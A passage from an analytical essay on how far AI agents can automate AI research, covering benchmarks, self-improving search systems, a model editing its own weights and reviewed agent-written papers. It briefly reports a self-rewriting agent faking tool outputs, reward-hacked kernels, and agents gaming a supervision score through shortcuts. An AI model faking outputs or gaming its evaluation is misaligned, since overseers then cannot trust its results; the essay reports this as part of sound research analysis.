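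The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that models have exhausted the suite only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar. He is right that the same tasks leave more room at 80%, where Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours. METR replies to requests for a stricter standard that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and be more sensitive to broken ones. But the horizons themselves can differ greatly even when their trends are similar. Claude Opus 4.5's first published horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

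METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks far longer than those in its earlier suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, and the human times for the new tasks are themselves estimates. Such estimates can be badly wrong. A contributor to the earlier suite found that METR's data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*).

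The update also tests judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the longer horizon doesn't mean agents can do a researcher's week of work, which includes deciding which questions to ask.

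### From test tasks to real research

METR's tasks would differ from research even without a ceiling. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although partly from weaker data. However, the length of the tasks agents can finish varies greatly between domains, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

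OpenAI has data on the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. Its September chart covers January to July 2026 and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and left out uncertain outcomes and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

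In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam finds much less progress in the same company's data. He had read the September chart as showing an 80% horizon that stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. Using the November data, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart by Google. Estimates that convert scores on the capability index into METR's horizons are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

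Both accounts of OpenAI's progress can be true. If we place its two groups of tasks at their midpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points can't confirm the shape of a curve, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the calculation shows how agents can improve a lot at long tasks while the length of task they can finish reliably hardly changes.

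The 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment addresses this, but its size is uncertain.

Part of the gap between Naam's figures and the benchmark comes from whose working time they use to measure a task's length. METR's human times come from people who are new to the code, as a freelance contractor would be. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold, but nobody has timed OpenAI's researchers on the tasks they hand over.

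Researchers also don't delegate a fixed set of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which requests suit an agent, but understate it if they now delegate harder work.

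An agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon averages over these differences. Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty for some work, because watching a training run can take a person hours without requiring much thought.

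### Counting dollars instead of hours

METR has tried another measure for work that is hard to score as success or failure because an agent can always make a little more progress. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers the agent's running costs, human labour and the compute for experiments.

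METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It put the human effort needed for each one-percent speed-up at about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a program that contributors had already improved 78 times. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

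Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

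## Letting programs search for better methods and better agents

An agent that has made a training program 1.5% faster can build its next attempt on the faster version. If an automatic test that takes little compute can tell good changes from bad ones, the agent can make hundreds of attempts without human intervention. Since 2025, researchers have used this kind of search to improve ordinary code, the agents that write the code, and the numbers inside a language model.

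### The search algorithm

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) both describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a working program, instructions and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs any version of the first and scores it.
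2. The system picks some of the better versions from its archive and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change.
4. The evaluator runs the changed version and scores it.
5. If the new version works and scores well, the system adds it to the archive. Then it returns to step 2.

One example is a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one H100 chip, a set-up that *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) and several other projects use. The evaluator measures how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a lower score is better. The script starts with a score of 0.998. The later scores in this example are invented.

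The agent reads the script and its log, and notices that the chip sits idle while the next batch of text loads. It rewrites the script to load one batch while the chip processes another. The model now trains on more text in its five minutes and scores 0.993, so the system adds the new script to its archive. Next, the agent doubles the learning rate. The score worsens to 1.020, and the system discards the change. A third change, to the batch size, gives 0.9925. If two runs of an identical script can differ by 0.001, this improvement of 0.0005 may be luck. A careful system would repeat the run, which takes another five minutes.

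The simplest searches keep only the best version, while an archive also keeps versions that are slightly worse but different. Suppose a fourth change scores 0.994, which is worse than the current best, but halves the memory the script needs. An archive could keep it because the freed memory allows a larger model, which may later beat every other version.

The search compounds only if its gains carry over to tasks and model sizes outside the search and an improved agent is better at finding the next improvement. A falling score doesn't show that both conditions hold.

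### Faster training code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a search of the simplest kind, in March 2026. An agent edits one training script, and the loop undoes any change that doesn't improve the score. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal blog post, Karpathy's agent made about 700 attempts on his own training code and kept 20 of the changes. Together, those changes cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%. At five minutes each, 700 runs add up to about 58 hours of training.

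Others have since built on the same set-up. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents started from the autoresearch baseline of 0.998 and reached 0.978 after 75 experiments, a reduction of 2%. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports improvements to all three training scripts it started from. In one run, an agent traced slow training to the software for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other.

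The improvements Karpathy's agent found also held on a model with twice as many layers, so they weren't specific to the model it had tested. But the larger model is still far smaller than a frontier model. A five-minute test also favors changes that help within five minutes. A higher learning rate, for example, can speed up early progress but leave the model worse at the end of a run that lasts weeks.

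The best evidence at frontier scale comes from AlphaEvolve, because Google uses its results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* adds that Google had also used AlphaEvolve's results in its data centres and chip designs.

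A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further gains, including a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to disk, a cut of nearly 9% in the storage that software takes up, and a doubling of training speed for a model at the payments company Klarna. These are the companies' own figures, and most concern the cost of running computers rather than the quality of AI models.

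Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so faster Gemini training feeds back into the search. But the feedback from a 1% saving is weak. It would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time.

### Agents that rewrite agents

The same search can improve an agent, because an agent is partly an ordinary program. The harness, the code around the language model, controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens after each answer.

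The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) takes its name from a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead. A coding agent from its archive edits its own code, and the resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 20% to 50%.

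An agent that gets better at coding may well get better at rewriting its own code, but getting better at judging scientific papers gives it no such advantage. *Hyperagents* (2026), from Meta and several universities, therefore puts two parts into one editable program. One does the task, and the other rewrites the whole program, including itself. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. That is about the same as the score of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which was designed for coding.

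Hyperagents also improved from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards that teach a simulated robot to move, and from 0.0 to 0.710 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. An existing hand-built system scores 0.630 on the second task. The starting agents were very simple, making only a single call to a language model, so large gains were easier. The zero on paper acceptance suggests that the first agent failed to answer in a usable form, since guessing between two possible answers would score much higher. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, as in some of the post-training tests.

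*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, produced an agent that matches or beats one that Weco's staff had developed over two years. AIDE² has two loops. In the outer loop, an agent proposes a rewrite of a research agent's harness. In the inner loop, the rewritten agent works on a fixed set of machine-learning and programming tasks with a fixed budget, and its grade is its average score on hidden data.

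Over eight days, the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's human-built agent. The final agent switches between five approaches to a problem instead of always refining its best solution. The first version read all its earlier attempts, while the final one reads a short summary of them. This made its prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. The loop also added a rule to avoid picking solutions that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed which solution the agent picked.

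Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 proposals | After 85 proposals | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
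| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the starting agent carry over to new tasks, but it is less clear that the search beat two years of human work. The agent it produced tied with the human-built agent on FML-Bench, and its lead on MLE-Bench is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. WeatherBench 2 was a single task with three attempts per agent, and the human-built agent's results on it varied widely. The lead on ALE-Bench is solid, but the human-built agent did no better there than the starting agent, a stripped-down version of an older Weco product, so Weco's two years of work had evidently focused on other things.

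The search used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, to test every agent. On ALE-Bench, the new harness also helped stronger models, and Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness beat Claude Fable 5 with the old one by 1,858 to 1,796. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5. A harness that makes up for a weak model's mistakes may help a frontier model less.

### How a search overfits its test

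A search that tries many changes and keeps the best will also keep some that help only on the test used to choose them. AIDE² shows how common this overfitting can be. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the score visible to the agents but failed to beat it on the hidden data. The search might have accepted them if it had used only the visible score.

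Hidden data doesn't protect against luck. Suppose that none of the 99 rewrites makes any difference and that grades vary only by chance. The first rewrite then has a one-in-two chance of beating the starting agent, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of accepted rewrites is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

A search that achieves nothing would therefore still appear to make about four successive improvements. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, so these counts are weak evidence on their own. The results on other benchmarks are much better evidence, because a lucky grade doesn't carry over to new tasks. By the same reasoning, if all 700 changes to Karpathy's script had been useless, about six would still have been kept. He kept 20, and the check on a deeper model makes them credible.

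Many projects skip this check. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the large gains reported for HarnessX and SIA, two systems from 2026, were measured only on the tasks used to tune their agents.

Searches can also find ways to cheat. The same blog post reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs show it faking tool outputs, and that its developers kept the final checking out of its reach. In AIDE², reward hacking became rarer even though nobody had selected for that. On a separate set of kernel-writing tasks, the share of cases in which a kernel lost most of its speed-up in real use or crashed fell from 55% to 32%.

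### A model that edits its own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² change only the code around a language model, while SIA also trains the model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint of 16 November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues made the model itself the program to improve. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to those parameters, also called weights. They blocked training, so the model had to write code that changed the weights directly, without an optimiser.

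In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice math problems, looked for the cause of its failures and wrote an edit. It could run itself up to 20 times to test its ideas. The researchers' software then checked the edit on problems the model couldn't access, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on one chip.

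The model withdrew in five of eight sessions. The three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers and raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which counted as a wrong answer. This edit cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. About 86% of finished answers were correct both before and after the edit, so it doesn't seem to have made the model better at mathematics. Getting stuck less often is useful, but fixing this fault can't raise accuracy by more than the fault had lowered it.

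Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the model in use "only gets better", and their chart shows a rising line. But the model never had more than one of the three gains at a time, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The line rises because the edits happened to come in ascending order of gain, which three edits would do by chance one time in six. A ninth session with a gain of two points would have made the line fall.

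Combining the edits might not help much more than the best one alone, since the two that worked both reduced the number of unfinished answers. The original model also did all of the editing. Letting an edited model run the next session would be the first real test of whether improvements compound, and Fan and colleagues leave that to future work.

In a second experiment, the model had to repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten some weights with noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 problems, and the repaired copy solved 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model correctly identified the damaged part, but it also changed 19 others. The correct change alone would have brought the copy to 55%.

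The result seems to depend on the model's size, since the version with 2 billion parameters made no edit and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise. Nobody has reported the same experiment on a frontier model, although a frontier model has edited a smaller one. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit a small model that tended to repeat itself, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The newspaper had found no independent replication of the self-editing result by 26 November.

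### Whether a better agent improves faster

The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at rewriting its own code. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, drops that assumption. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it guides the search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. An agent with a mediocre coding score can therefore be a better parent than one with a higher score.

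Hyperagents offer the most direct evidence that AI agents can get better at improving themselves. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds of rewriting, these hyperagents had gained 0.630 on the new task, while those without that history had gained nothing. One likely reason is that the evolved versions had built general tools, including a record of how each generation had performed and a memory for lessons. But The Decoder reports that the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the improvement ran over several rounds.

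People also still wrote the rules for choosing which agents to develop further. In early experiments, hyperagents could change these rules too. Their versions beat random selection but not the rules that people had designed.

In AIDE²'s main run, Weco's human-built agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites, and the improved agents never took over the search. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison, called the ignition test. They had the agent from proposal 47 and the human-built agent each run three new 50-step searches from the same starting point. If the loop's gains compound, the improved agent should find improvements faster or reach a higher grade.

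The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, which may be a sign of faster improvement. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were only three searches for each agent and the searches differed widely. They consider a decisive test too expensive, since it would need more searches and a full evaluation of every agent those searches produce.

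## Giving agents an open research question

AIDE² could make 99 attempts without supervision because a program graded each one. Many research questions have no such program. In the optimiser example, "Does the new optimiser save 20% of the computation?" has a numerical answer, so an agent can try changes until the number improves. "Why does the saving shrink on larger models?" is an open question, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an explanation, which experiments could rule one out, and when she has enough evidence to stop. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out that in open-ended research, somebody must choose a direction before there is a verifiable objective.

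### Submitting agents' papers for review

If no program can grade the work, people have to. One way is to send an agent's paper to a conference, where anonymous researchers review the submissions. In 2025, the company Sakana AI entered three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 in a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A workshop is a smaller event alongside the main conference, usually with a lower bar for acceptance. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, one of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold, though a prior agreement required its withdrawal. Zochi, a system made by the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

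Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading conference, assigned some papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Agents also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones accepted. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty can expect two acceptances. Sakana's three submissions are on record, but one acceptance in three is little evidence of how often its system produces good research.

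### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who already knew the question in depth, so they gave an agent the central question of a good paper that wasn't public yet and had the paper's own authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

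The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, "Personas", was whether one can split a language model's personality into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent had to find a method, test whether the traits were independent, and check the effect on a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

The second question concerned TabPFN, one of a family of models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy unnoticed when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had dropped but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use something specific to this family of models.

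Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credits, web access and five days, which the organisers later extended to six. It could also start subagents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it by NeurIPS's criteria. Three outside AI tools offered further reviews. The organisers also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no advice on the research itself.

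The original authors rejected both papers. Personas got 2 out of 6 ("reject") and TabPFN got 1 ("strong reject").

In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found that the alternative method the agent recommended was essentially a published one. In the Personas paper, the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason, and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count could exaggerate how well the method controls the trait.

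The agents did better at other parts of the work. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also considered one minor finding significant. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and got four rented machines working again after repeated crashes. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

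### Where the agents went wrong

In trial runs, agents settled on an approach too early, so the organisers asked for 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged that less was enough. The instruction didn't help. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but got a basic positive result from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

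The agents rejected these ideas based on tests that were too small to justify it and mostly used synthetic or hand-picked data. Because the agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, they discarded the best ideas first, on weak evidence. Africa observed that the hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one the agent discarded.

The agents were also warned about many of the problems that Nguyen and Africa later found. Their own reviewing subagents raised these problems over fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that nothing would work. But the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When a reviewer said that hand-picked data couldn't support a conclusion,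 the agents tended to disclose that the data were hand-picked, whereas a good researcher would have collected better data.

The agents did correct smaller mistakes, such as an error in a statistic that had seemed to reverse the TabPFN result. But neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although it could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the experiment's design may have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Agents on post-training tasks had also stuck to their first strategy, even though they had a score to guide them.

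Lack of money wasn't the reason, since the Personas agent used just over a third of its budget for model calls and the TabPFN agent about 40%. With seven hours still left, one agent stopped work and called its paper finished, although its reviewing subagent had just rejected the latest draft. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models' estimates of how much can be done in an hour come from human writing, and so don't account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

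### How much weight two rejections can bear

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. A blind reviewer could not have held that against it. But the main objections don't depend on who wrote the papers. A few failed attempts can't prove that something is impossible, and AI reviewers with no competing paper had raised the same problem.

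The organisers weren't neutral either. The core team thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon, and one member co-authored the original TabPFN paper. The team disclosed both facts, published its logs and invited others to check its interpretation. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members, Kapoor and Narayanan, say they are interested in adding people who disagree with them to the core team of future evaluations.

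The software may have held the agents back. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each restart erased some of what the agent had in memory. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running its own models as agents. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. It found a real dataset that had shifted over time or between groups, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, its contribution wasn't new, and its AI reviewer rejected the drafts.

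The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw was to blame, but it doesn't show how newer models would do. Fable 5 was already available, but Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the company's strongest model. Their results apply to agents from mid-2026 working on questions that had taken human teams months.

### Nine agents and a single score

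A few months earlier, agents at Anthropic had far outdone human researchers on a problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" model with half a billion parameters stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples for a "student" with four billion. In the main test, each label states which of two chat answers is better. The teacher makes many mistakes, and the task is to train the student to do as well as if every label were correct. The measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of a gap closed, as in RSI Arena. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it matches a student trained on correct labels.

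Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. One of their methods kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the student itself grouped similar texts. That method alone scored 0.75.

People had made the problem suitable for this kind of work by choosing the question, preparing the data, supplying working versions of earlier methods, and setting up a server that accepted unlimited submissions and returned a PGR for each. They also gave each agent a different, vaguely worded starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, instead of more than four times. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project,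 says the company deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

The human baseline was also modest. The researchers spent fourteen person-days tuning existing methods, which isn't the best they could do, and the agents were free to invent new ones. Still, a fourfold improvement for $18,000 is a real achievement, and several of the agents' methods followed approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

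It is less clear how useful the methods are elsewhere. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, both well above the human-tuned methods. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the company may not have tried the best candidate.

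Even with a carefully designed score, people had to check how the agents earned it. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student pick it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

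Anthropic suggests that having many ideas might compensate for a lack of research judgement, because agents can run so many cheap experiments that they eventually find what a researcher with better judgement would have tried first. This is plausible when each experiment produces a reliable score. The Personas agent had no such score, so even if it had produced a hundred more ideas, somebody would still have had to judge which of them answered the question.

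### Measuring the judgement behind experiments

If judgement is what agents lack, measuring it separately from their ability to write code would help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. *TasteVal* has eight problems, such as choosing data for training a language model, and allows each attempt 40 hours on one H100 chip within five days.

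The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They had the same coding agent and budgets, but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline for that problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn report two measures. The compute multiplier compares how much computation the expert and the model need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores regardless of time, with each score measured as the gain over a deliberately weak solution.

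The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. At these rates, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier 1.8-fold.

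The two measures can diverge this much, even though they come from the same attempts, because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. The model's compute multiplier is 2, although its final score is only 10% better. A company that wants to reach a known standard with fewer chips would care about the compute multiplier, but the difference in final scores is a better guide to how good the results are becoming.

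The three-month figure is also based on models released over less than a year, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't claim it covers all of research judgement. In every task, the agent was given the problem and could check its progress against a score.

Newer models are making better use of extra time. After 30 hours of computation, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But the experts were better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this. The agents in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake when they discarded hypotheses after one small test.

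Good judgement also includes predicting results, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to use computation to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A naive guess is that the score will be the same as last time. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that random variation would allow.

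None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one that doesn't exist in the literature. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either; 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified one. Forty hours of work on a well-defined problem apparently doesn't require invention, so TasteVal can't show whether models are capable of it.

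### Choosing what to work on

The choice of problem is harder to test, because experts often disagree about what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a model. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in ratings, on which the estimated agreement is 77%.

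The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. Most models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. So models do worse than researchers even where researchers have a fairly clear preference. But nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with the researchers may sometimes be right.

The same problem affects *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares more than 90,000 proposals by agents with papers that researchers published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the researchers. They were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches that people later pursued. Agents in the shadow evaluations showed a similar weakness, forming sensible first hypotheses but making poor decisions afterwards. However, a proposal can differ from what people publish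 because it is worse or because it is more original, and the comparison can't show which.

Results from political science suggest that AI is improving faster at designing studies than at choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also describe TasteVal's three-month doubling as growth in AI's ability to direct its own research. This overstates the result, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions.

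### Taking the score away

The agents that succeeded at Anthropic ran an older Claude model than the ones that failed in the shadow evaluations, so a more capable model doesn't explain the difference. What people supplied is a better candidate:

| Project | Who chose the question | How agents could measure progress | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Authors of the original papers | Written reviews by AI tools, but no reliable score | Advice on how long to explore |
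| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | PGR after every submission | Data, earlier methods, starting directions |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | Score after each completed experiment | Data, a separate coding agent |

The comparison isn't controlled. A paper had to contain something experts accepted as new, while the agents at Anthropic only had to raise a metric above the level two people had reached in a week. The agents also had a larger budget and could share findings with each other.

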